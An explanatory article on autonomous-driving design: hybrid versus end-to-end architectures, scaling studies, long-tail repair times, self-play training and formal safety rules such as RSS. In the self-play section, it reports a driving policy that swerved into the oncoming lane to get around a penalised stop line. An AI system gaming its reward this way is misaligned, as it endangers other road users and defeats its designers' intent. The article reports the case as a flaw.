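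They argue separately for keeping some calculations out of the network. ChatGPT, they note, writes a short program when asked to multiply 3456 by 3678, because a calculator is better at multiplication than a network trained on examples. Driving has similar problems. A car braking steadily stops in a distance of v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour and 6 metres per second squared, that is about 16 metres, and a developer gains nothing by making a network estimate it from millions of recordings. The formula doesn't predict whether the tyres will grip, and that estimate may well have to be learned.

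### How fast to pass a row of parked cars

Mobileye made a more political argument before the bias-variance post. On a residential street with vehicles parked on both sides, a car can drive slowly in case a child runs out, or faster to avoid holding up traffic. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) say the way a car balances these aims must be transparent, so that the public can influence it through regulation. If the software contains an explicit speed limit for such streets, a regulator can read it and demand a lower one. A pure end-to-end system has no such limit to read, because it learns how fast to drive from recordings.

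Elluswamy's objection to hand-set penalties applies here, since nobody knows the right speed for every street. But if the choice of speed is left to whoever selects the training data, people outside the company have little chance to see it or object.

They also demand controllability, meaning that engineers can immediately fix a repeatable mistake without making the rest of the driving worse. An engineer can lower an explicit speed limit in an afternoon, but making a network drive more slowly may require new examples, retraining and a check that nothing else has changed. To argue that retraining can break other behaviour, the 2023 post cites reports that GPT-4 got worse as OpenAI tried to improve it, but these reveal very little about driving models in 2026. Elluswamy predicts the opposite, that retraining on old and new cases together reduces such breakages. Neither side gives figures for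 how often a repair causes a new fault. In any hybrid with a learned path generator, engineers have this kind of control only over the behaviour that explicit limits cover.

Mobileye's newest position is closer to Tesla's. "The bitter lesson isn't wrong", write Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, who now call scaling necessary but not sufficient. Their concern is with the usual training objective, which is to make the average error small. A fallen motorcyclist lying in the road is so rare that it barely affects the average, even if the car fails to recognise one every time. They propose to minimise this instead:

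the maximum, over all kinds of scene s, of the average error on variations of s.

The maximum directs training to the worst kind of scene. The average within each kind stops a single mislabelled image from dominating.

To find those scenes, Mobileye built an AI agent called Meteor. In one example, Meteor generates the hypothesis that a network may fail to detect people whose head or legs are hidden. It searches millions of hours of driving footage for descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", then runs the network on the matching images. If the errors are much worse than average, the images go into training. When there is no more real footage of this kind, a generative model produces synthetic examples.

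This is a sensible way to look for failures, and developers of pure end-to-end systems could also use it. The post gives no failure rates from before and after the method was used. Meteor also searches only for failures it can name, so it may miss the sort of detail in Elluswamy's chicken example. A companion piece, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), argues that each additional hour of driving teaches a network less about rare events, but adds that this "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work".

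### General Motors and NVIDIA

GM's compound AI is similar to Waymo's design, with shared layers, readable outputs and guardrails. Agarwal says the readable outputs also help during training, because reinforcement learning can use them to reward progress and penalise collisions or leaving the road. Engineers can train some components in advance and test them individually, which should make faults quicker to trace.

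There is also a commercial reason. GM wants to build one general system and distil all its products from it, ranging from basic driver assistance to cars that need no driver, so that lessons from one product can improve the others. But Agarwal presents the architecture as a way of solving "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the remaining rare situations to further research, although whether a driverless car can be trusted depends on how it handles them.

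NVIDIA separates the learned system from the conventional one more. Its DRIVE AV software, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a classical safety stack (Kani, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*). The end-to-end system runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and reasons about a scene before choosing an action, while the classical stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. When NVIDIA launched Halos, its wider safety system for autonomous vehicles, its lead researcher in the field, Marco Pavone, said that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can't certify the parts of such a system one at a time and then draw a conclusion about the whole, but they can do more of this with the rule-based functions around the network, which NVIDIA designs to stay within defined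 bounds.

The classical stack has its own perception, so it may detect a cyclist that Alpamayo misses, which is less likely with a check that shares the path generator's layers. When the two stacks disagree, something has to choose between them. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's components, which presumably does this. If it chooses the classical stack too readily, the car will be stuck behind every double-parked van that the rules don't cover, but if it seldom chooses that stack, the stack adds little protection.

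Kani cites Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor, which named the CLA the best performer of 2025. The tests are useful evidence about crash protection, emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, but they don't measure how well the car decides when to pull out around a van. Mercedes is also introducing the system in the United States as supervised driving, so a human is there to catch errors that both stacks miss.

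### What structure costs

The main objection to all these designs is that a description of the scene loses information. Agarwal agrees that modular systems have this problem, and lists avoiding the "perception-to-behavior bottleneck" as an advantage of pure end-to-end systems. GM and Waymo avoid the bottleneck by giving the path generator embeddings as well as objects.

But this weakens the claim that their systems are easy to interpret. As with Elluswamy's three-dimensional reconstructions, a correct list of objects doesn't show that the path generator used it. The supplier Bosch trains separate perception, fusion and planning blocks together and lets the interfaces between them adapt. Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin, Bosch Mobility's technology chief, had no good answer when asked at a conference how readable those interfaces were.

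In Waymo's and GM's systems, the readable description has its clearest effect in the final check, which can reject a path only if the path endangers something in the description.

Another reply is that hand-written parts have bugs too. Tesla has promoted its network as free of "glue code", the software that connects separate modules, and leaving out that code removes a place where engineers can make mistakes. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer that the bugs move into the code that selects and labels training data, such as a filter for removing rolling stops, and may be harder to find there. They are probably right that the bugs don't disappear, but a hybrid needs both glue code and code for preparing training data, so their answer doesn't show that a hybrid will contain fewer mistakes overall.

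The independent specialists Yoshida interviewed generally saw the same trade-off. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at the research centre AI Sweden, said end-to-end training simplifies the engineering but makes finding the source of a fault "just short of impossible". Koopman thought it would get a robotaxi through the first 90 percent of the work with much less effort, but considered it dangerous.

### Where the developers still disagree

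In slides for investors, Mobileye once classed Waymo and itself as compound systems and Tesla as end-to-end. The division is less clear now. Waymo trains end to end, while Tesla's network can output descriptions of the scene. In 2024, Waymo researchers published EMMA, a model that goes from camera images to driving decisions. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Runsheng Xu, Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues at Waymo released about 12 hours of rare driving situations for end-to-end research.

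| Developer | Training of the driving model | Readable description of the scene | What can overrule the learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | End to end | Objects and road elements, available while driving | A separate, partly learned validation layer |
| General Motors | End to end, with some parts trained in advance | Tracks and a map, which also feed the path generator | Guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins |
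| NVIDIA | End to end, beside a classical stack | Produced by the classical stack | The classical safety stack |
| Mobileye | Largely in separate parts | A model of the surroundings, which planning uses | Formal safety rules |
| Tesla | End to end | Outputs that engineers can request | Nothing separate, in Elluswamy's three talks |
| Wayve | End to end | A "safety map" produced by the network | No attached rule-based system |

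The last column shows the clearest remaining difference. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether regulators or recordings of human drivers should determine how fast a car passes parked vehicles, and no experiment will settle that. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- How quickly do dangerous failures become rarer as data and models grow, and does the improvement continue in the long tail?
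- How many dangerous paths does an explicit check stop, and how often does it reject a safe one or create a new hazard?
- Do lidar, radar, detailed maps and language models prevent failures that a camera-based network would otherwise have?
- Can a driving model detect that a scene is unfamiliar early enough to slow down?
- How well do simulations and other tests before deployment predict what happens on the road?
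- Over comparable driverless miles, do hybrid systems crash less often than pure end-to-end ones?

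## Do failures fall fast enough as models and data grow?

Driving models generally improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Tesla's bet depends on how fast the models improve and whether the rare failures that cause crashes also become less frequent.

The usual pattern is a power law, in which multiplying a resource by some factor always divides the error by the same amount. Suppose that dangerous failures fall as computing power C to the power −0.2, an exponent chosen only for illustration. To make failures ten times rarer, a developer then needs

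10^(1/0.2) = 100,000 times the compute.

If the failure rate scales with compute at an exponent of −0.5, a hundred times the compute cuts failures tenfold. In 2024 Mobileye estimated that Tesla's supervised system would have to be about a million times more reliable before drivers could look away. At an exponent of −0.2, that improvement would take 10^30 times the compute, which nobody will ever have. A developer who relies on scale therefore needs either a much steeper curve or a way to reduce failures that doesn't depend on scale.

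### Waymo's 84 models

Waymo has published the most thorough measurement. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. Human safety drivers did all of this driving, which covered about 5.6 million miles. The team used seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

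The models never processed a camera image. Their input was a description of the scene from Waymo's perception system: the positions, speeds and sizes of road users over the past five seconds, line segments for the road, and the state of the traffic lights. From this, each model predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The training loss was high when a model had given a low probability to what people then did. The researchers describe it with the formula

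L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, α and β are constants. As the model and the dataset grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero. E stays, because people in identical situations do different things and no model can predict which.

Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the model size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget C. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 4.3 times larger on 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget, but they don't give the rate at which crashes become rarer.

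Waymo's results suggest how much more compute and data a larger driving model would need. Musk has said that version 15 of Tesla's software will be about ten times larger. If Waymo's ratios held for a network that works from pixels, which nobody has shown, that increase would require about 39 times the compute and five times the data. For a given amount of compute, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much driving is going straight that a model needs a lot of data to cover anything else.

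Even with the best division of the budget, the loss curved towards a floor, and a power law plus a constant fitted it much better than a pure power law. The researchers mainly suspect the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the basic scene description, though the floor might also be the true unpredictability of traffic. If the scene description is the cause, a network that receives pixels should have a lower floor, as Elluswamy's argument about chicken legs would imply.

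The most important result came from closed-loop tests. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each model to follow a route, then had it drive through 30-second simulated scenarios among a mix of recorded and simulated road users. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one close to the others, favoring paths that made more progress. The number of failed scenarios fell as training compute grew, again following a power law plus a constant. This is good evidence that improving prediction can also improve driving.

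The published curve is weaker evidence about safety because it combines three kinds of failure: causing a collision, getting much further than the human driver had, and getting much less far. It therefore doesn't show how much of the decline was in collisions. For example, a car that waited behind a double-parked van would fail if the human had gone round it. Part of the constant may also be harmless, because one good driver stops at a changing light where another continues, and a model can't match both.

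No one can convert the curve into failures per mile either, because Waymo chose the scenarios for being interesting. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving failures. The dataset's 5.6 million miles are only about ten times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, so it can contain very few crashes.

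In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching other vehicles were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A car passes many others in a day, so this could greatly increase the useful training data a fleet collects, although Waymo's own sensors made all the recordings in this experiment.

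### Learning from camera images

Networks that start from pixels have more to learn, and the results for them are less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple end-to-end network at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured the distance between the car's predicted and real positions three seconds later. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error by less than 3 percent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

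By their estimate, a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about 273,000, which is 33 times the whole dataset. These figures are probably too low, because when the researchers fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, it predicted 4,793 hours for a level of accuracy that took 8,192.

This is less discouraging for Tesla and Wayve for two reasons. Tesla's fleet drives 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half, by Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day, though Tesla keeps little of that data. The network was also small, which caused a good part of the slowdown. When Naumann and colleagues gave it an image encoder with about twice as many parameters, it reached the same accuracy with around 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192.

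The closed-loop result is harder to explain away. In two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic, the researchers measured how far the car went before it left the drivable area. The distance increased until the network had 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about a kilometre. Another 32-fold increase in data improved the open-loop scores but not the distance. Enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help, and neither did making the training images look more like the simulator's.

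Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors building up under imitation learning. No company would sell a car that left the road every kilometre, so the plateau is better evidence about plain imitation learning than about the systems on sale.

An earlier study had found much the same. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours, with camera and lidar data. Several of the researchers worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In open-loop tests the error fell as the amount of data to the power −0.188, so halving it would take about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests they found no power law. Scores for efficiency and navigation rose steadily, but safety rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. (Baniodeh and colleagues cite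 this study as finding a power law in both kinds of test, which is not what it reports.)

Waymo's models may have kept improving in simulation because the simulator gave them the same kind of tidy scene description they had received in training. Models that use cameras also have to cope with artificial images. If that explains the difference, some of the plateau may be a fault of the simulators. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest instead that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared networks of different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. This seems less likely because the NVIDIA and Li Auto teams also each scaled up a single design, so it can't account for their results. The studies also defined failure differently, so no one can yet say how quickly a camera-based system's dangerous failures decline.

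### Getting more from each frame

A recording contains millions of pixels, but an imitation model learns only from the few numbers that describe the driver's path. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) call this a "supervision deficit" in *DriveVLA-W0*. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict camera images as well as actions. To predict the next image well, a model has to represent how the scene is changing. They used training sets of 70,000, 700,000 and then 70 million frames.

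At the largest scale, training two models to predict images as well as actions reduced their collision rates by 19.7 and 15.9 percent, compared with training them on actions alone. The benefit was much less consistent with 700,000 frames, where each model got worse on one of the two measures. Training a model to predict images therefore seems to help mainly when there is a lot of data.

In the same figures, collisions decline slowly as training data grows. With a hundredfold increase, from 700,000 to 70 million frames, collisions fell by 14 and 22 percent in the models trained only on actions, and by 25 and 41 percent in those that also predicted images. The largest of these reductions corresponds to an exponent of about −0.12 and is far from tenfold. However, two data points don't establish a scaling law, and the test had only 100 scenarios, which Li and colleagues chose to be difficult.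 They also computed collisions by a method in which other road users don't react to the car.

Increasing model size alone helped less than expected. At the largest data scale, an older type of network had a higher collision rate with 7 billion parameters than with 50 million. But when Li and colleagues compared three methods of producing the path, they found some support for the bitter lesson, the idea that simple, general methods win as data and computing power grow. The simplest method, which generates the path one token at a time, did worst on a small public dataset and best on 70 million frames. Its collision rate there was 35 percent below that of the method that had won on the small dataset, so a developer who chose between them in small experiments would have picked a worse method for large-scale training.

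### What happens inside the network before a crash

A driving score can't show whether a model avoids crashes by anticipating other drivers or by following simple habits that usually work, such as staying behind the car in front. To investigate this, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained one model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, on growing numbers of nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The models received positions and a map, and the scenes had no traffic lights.

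The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal signals. The probe predicted which square of an 8-by-8 grid around the car another vehicle would occupy between one and four seconds later. If it did better than the same classifier trained on the raw input, the network had computed something useful about where that vehicle was going.

The imitation model's driving nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, and the probe's results levelled off at about 10,000. The reinforcement-learning model had far fewer collisions than the imitation model. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles but still failed to single out the nearby vehicles that were getting closer.

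Jeon and colleagues also deleted other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. Both models then left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier without traffic. The models had been relying on other vehicles for something besides avoiding them, perhaps as a clue to where the road went. Elluswamy worries about this kind of spurious correlation. Performance dropped less in models trained on more data, which gives some support to his remedy.

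In runs that ended in a collision, the imitation model's signal for the area around the critical car became strong only in the last second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres in a second and needs about 16 metres to stop under firm braking, so a car that starts braking then can't stop in time. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern in far fewer crashes.

This finding needs some care because it is based only on crashes. If a network usually identifies the dangerous car in time and avoids it, the sample excludes those successes and will contain mostly late reactions. Comparing the crashes with near misses would show how common the problem is.

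In the last experiment, Jeon and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to better plans. They altered a network's internal signal for one vehicle to indicate a different future position, then used another probe to read the car's own planned path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a more advanced imitation model. In most cases they created a false threat, and the plan often moved to avoid it. In 34 cases they corrected a mistaken prediction, and the plan often returned to a safer path.

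These plans were read from inside the network and not driven, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes a correction would prevent. It does suggest that the networks can use a good prediction when they have one. Training a network to pick out the dangerous car early may therefore help more than adding more ordinary scenes. Developers of hybrid systems could do that with explicit tracks of other vehicles, and developers of end-to-end systems could add the same training target.

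### How long it takes to shorten the tail

Even if engineers could repair each failure as soon as a car encountered it, they would still have to wait for the next one. In Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's example, with 1,000 one-in-a-billion situations and a fleet that drives a million hours a day, the wait grows with each repair.

The fleet finds about one situation a day at first, one every two days with 500 left, and one every ten days with 100 left. Removing 900 of them, which makes failures ten times rarer, takes

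1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,298 days.

The first 100 repairs take about 105 days and the last 100 about 691. A larger fleet shortens the wait proportionally. The wait would be about 525 days at the 4.4 million hours a day that Elluswamy's figure implies, provided that every failure is detected.

The result depends far more on the shape of the tail than on the size of the fleet. In each row of this table, the system starts with one failure per million hours and the fleet drives a million hours a day.

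| Dangerous situations | Chance of each in an hour | Time to make failures ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 2,298 days |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | About 630 years |

A developer who knew only the average time between failures couldn't tell these three systems apart. Real tails presumably contain a mixture. The more common situations turn up first, and progress slows as only the rarer ones remain. This could produce the flattening curves that the scaling studies report.

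The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one situation and that engineers have to wait for that situation to occur on the road. Supporters of learned driving have good reasons to dispute both assumptions.

### One repair, many situations

If learning to handle one situation also meant learning to handle nine similar ones, the 1,000 situations would form 100 groups, each turning up once in 100 days, and the 2,298 days would fall to 226.

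Zheng and colleagues found signs of this kind of generalisation. They removed two types of situation from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting in a queue to turn. With 50,000 training clips, the model did worse on these than on similar situations that it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than in the comparison situations. It had apparently combined high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which were in its data. These were open-loop tests, and some situations, such as a mattress in the fast lane, may not be combinations of familiar ones. Still, assuming that a model must learn every situation separately clearly overstates how much it has to learn.

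Developers can also collect more data on situations the model handles badly. Zheng and colleagues increased the number of clips of a car joining a highway from a side road from 643 to 2,569, while keeping the whole dataset the same size. The model's error in that situation fell by 23 percent. By their scaling curve, a similar improvement in the average error would require quadrupling the entire dataset, which means adding 6 million clips rather than fewer than 2,000. But someone must first discover that the car is bad at joining highways.

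Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate part of that choice. Their method, MOSAIC, sorts clips into groups, for example by city, and uses small training runs to estimate how much each group would improve the final score. It describes the gain from adding n clips from a group as

a(1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most that the group can contribute and τ is how quickly its value runs out. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, always from the group that promises the largest gain. Curvy suburban roads in Pittsburgh may improve one part of the score, for instance, and dense traffic in Las Vegas another. The method matched the score of a model trained on all the data with 42 percent fewer clips, and outperformed other ways of choosing data with up to 80 percent less.

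That is a large saving, but it shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. If failures were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.2, making each clip as useful as five would reduce them by about 28 percent. Careful selection also helps a model reach its performance ceiling sooner, but doesn't raise that ceiling. Groups as broad as cities won't reveal a rare situation that no one has thought to look for.

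Some gaps need a different kind of data. The driving model in openpilot, comma's driver-assistance software, has 382 million parameters and learned from a large amount of real driving, but it can't turn at junctions. *LaWanle* (2026) describes an attempt to teach it. The model drives through 719 simulated scenes, and software uses the map to label each position the model reaches with a path back to the lane. In some runs the simulator knocks the car slightly off course near a junction, so that the model also learns to recover. Collecting the data took about 28 hours of processor time and training about eight, which is very little by industry standards.

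Naumann and colleagues recommend this remedy for their plateau. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes similar work on openpilot, reports that the resulting policy was competitive and transferred well to other benchmarks. It also reports negative results for data selection, more practice drives and longer training, so this method has its own limits. The training covered only steering, while the original model and a layer of rules still controlled speed.

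### Practising against copies of itself

Self-play needs no human examples. Copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulator and learn by reinforcement, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the best-known system, Gigaflow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. That is about three and a half times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. However, the human average depends heavily on place, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. Gigaflow's cars also had exact information about where everything was, and shared the road with copies of themselves.

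*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to networks that use images. Its simulator draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips, which makes it about 1,000 times faster than a photorealistic one. A small policy that receives exact positions first learns by self-play. A larger network then trains on the drawn images with the small policy as its teacher, and the researchers finally adapt its vision to real photographs. They use a teacher because reinforcement learning directly from images takes a great deal of computation. In a test with a simpler network, copying a teacher reached the same score as reinforcement learning in about 3,000 times fewer steps. *CLEAR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to an end-to-end driver, reports that training failed to converge when each update used a batch of only 256 samples.

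In the box world, the self-play network's driving score kept rising with practice, while a model trained by plain imitation levelled off at about 100 million steps. On a photorealistic benchmark, the self-play network averaged 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving, but on the hardest scenarios it scored much lower, 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the human-trained network tended to drive fast enough to escape cars that were trying to hit it, while theirs gave way and got stuck. In crashes, the self-play network was travelling at 2 metres a second on average and the human-trained network at 5. They argue that self-play produces the safer driving style, which is plausible, but their network still completed only half of each route on average.

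Self-play can also supply rare events on demand. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from Applied Intuition that adds crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians to real road maps. Its policy, trained without human driving to copy, ranked first on both a standard planning benchmark and one made up of rare interactions. It also drove correctly in left-hand traffic without being explicitly taught to. This is the best answer so far to Mobileye's calculation, since a simulator can stage in an afternoon events that a fleet might meet once in years. But it works only for the kinds of event that the engineers included, and for decisions made from a correct list of objects. The simulator represents objects as boxes, so training in it can't teach a camera system to recognise debris at dusk.

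The policy also learns only what its score rewards, as Sisask and colleagues found when they tried to build on Gigaflow for use in Tartu, Estonia. On one standard set of test routes, their policies scored about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on a single processor, though larger networks had made little difference in early tests. The better of their two networks collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but it had trouble obeying traffic law.

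Their simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. Most of the others came from a difference between the simulator's rule and the benchmark's. At stop signs, the policy generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming, because the researchers had treated stop signs as yield signs, which are far more common in Tartu. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 percent involved no vehicle that the car needed to yield to, but in 14 percent the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

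## What explicit rules add to a learned driver

The simulated cars that drove around a stop line in the Tartu experiment had been trained with a rule against crossing it, but no software enforced the rule after training. Engineers can put a rule into a learned system at three points, and their choice affects how much the rule can guarantee.

Suppose developers want a car to leave at least 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist. They can include the rule in training, so that every closer pass lowers the network's score. The trained network will usually leave enough room, but it may still pass too close in a scene unlike those it trained on. Developers can also guide the network's output while the car drives, for example by choosing among several proposed paths, or by sending a command to slow down and having the network generate the manoeuvre. This helps only if the network can produce a suitable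 path. Or they can add a validation layer, which measures the clearance of the finished path and rejects anything under 1.5 metres. Only the validation layer sets a firm limit, and it needs a fallback for when it rejects a path, such as a second planner or the brakes.

### A formula for a safe gap

The best-known attempt to define such limits is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to prove that a planner's decisions were safe because they thought road testing could never show this. Their target was one death per billion hours, which they put at a thousand times better than human drivers. They estimated that showing a car met this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software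 would mean starting again.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. No one can prove that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if the cars around it swerve into it. Under the five rules of RSS, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given. It must also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

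To turn the first rule into mathematics, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the worst. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes too. The smallest safe gap between them is

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
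- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- b_max, the hardest braking it allows for in the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

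Take two cars travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of half a second, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If b_min is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 38.5 and the gap to about 24 metres, so the guarantee depends on the chosen parameters. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4, a car with b_min set to 6 will follow at 24 metres when it needs 43. If the front car can brake at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less, and a car following at 24 metres could hit it.

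Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, but that setting b_max very high makes traffic impossible. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must treat it as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 68 metres. They want regulators to choose values such as b_max, which fits Mobileye's later argument that the public should be able to influence how cautiously cars drive.

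The proof is short. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must stay within its acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or once both cars have stopped. If there is room at both moments, the cars can't collide in between, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to check this part of RSS, and describes a method for carrying the proof over into working code.

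*Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions, with guarantees that hold when everyone on the road follows its rules. People often won't, so in mixed traffic the proof covers only crashes the car would cause, not every crash it might be in. The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars are known.

### Training a network to obey signs

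Most driving networks learn traffic law only from recordings of drivers who mostly obey it. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested how much better a network does when it is trained specifically to follow the rules. They programmed a simulator with the rules for 34 road signs, placed the signs on real street layouts from Moscow, and built 5,800 test drives in which obeying the sign requires a deliberate decision. In some drives, the shortest route runs past a no-entry sign, but a longer route is legal. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

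Ordinary planners passed between 2.9 and 9.0 percent of the tests, but they had no explicit information about the rules. Adding code that forced each planner to comply, for instance by braking hard before a stop line, raised pass rates to between 64 and 80 percent. One of the networks, PlanT-2, was then retrained on the best of these drives, with the signs as an additional input. Its pass rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent with no rule code running.

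The same network had passed 67.3 percent when the rule code constrained it directly, so training worked slightly better than overriding. The trained network also collided in 12 percent of drives, compared with 28.5 percent under the override. This is probably because the training examples showed whole manoeuvres, chosen from the successes of eight planners, while the override only corrected PlanT-2's own actions near the sign.

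Smirnova and colleagues also removed the identity of the signs from the retrained network's input. Its pass rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent on a matched set of drives, which is good evidence that the network was using the signs and had not just learned to drive more carefully.

It still broke the rule in 3.4 percent of drives, and in about 19 percent of those with crosswalks or roundabouts, where it had to deal with other road users. In another quarter, it obeyed the sign but never reached the destination. The test was also easier than street driving because the simulator identified the sign for the network and each drive targeted only one rule.

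Engineers can also penalise violations during reinforcement learning. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) ended a simulated drive and deducted a point whenever their model crashed, ran a red light, ignored a stop sign or left its lane or route. The model earned points for progress and for finishing. Over 220 routes in a standard simulator, its driving score rose from 76.5 to 78.5, and the share of routes it completed successfully rose from 50 to 56 percent. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the rewards for progress.

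### Steering the path as the network produces it

Instructing a network to stop is useful only if the instruction affects the path it plans. Some recent models output both a decision in words and a path, but Zhang and colleagues found that the path can depend little on the decision. In MindDrive, the model they built on, the speed decision contradicted the planned path in 83.5 percent of frames. When they forced the decision to a different value, the path changed to match it less than a third of the time.

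Their own model chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate), with a target such as the speed to reach. The recordings contain only one decision for each scene, so a network can learn to copy the path and ignore the decision. To prevent this, the researchers added a matching path for every other decision that was safe and legal in that scene. After training with these added paths, when a decision was forced on the model, the path followed it at least 99 percent of the time.

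Researchers added two hand-written rules to a learned driver without retraining it. One required the car to stop or slow for a red light, and the other required it to stop when a collision was near. Over ten routes, the rules took control in 28 percent of time steps, and the planned path complied in 7,372 out of 7,375. The driving score still fell from 53.09 to 51.57.

The drop is weak evidence that the rules did harm. Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive twice on about 220 routes and estimated that a single run's score varies by about one point. On ten routes, the variation should be nearly five points, much more than the drop. They also tested only whether the network would carry out the rules, not whether the rules were good. The result does show that a network can follow rules almost perfectly without driving better. For example, following a rule that stops the car for a red light governing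 a different lane makes the driving worse.

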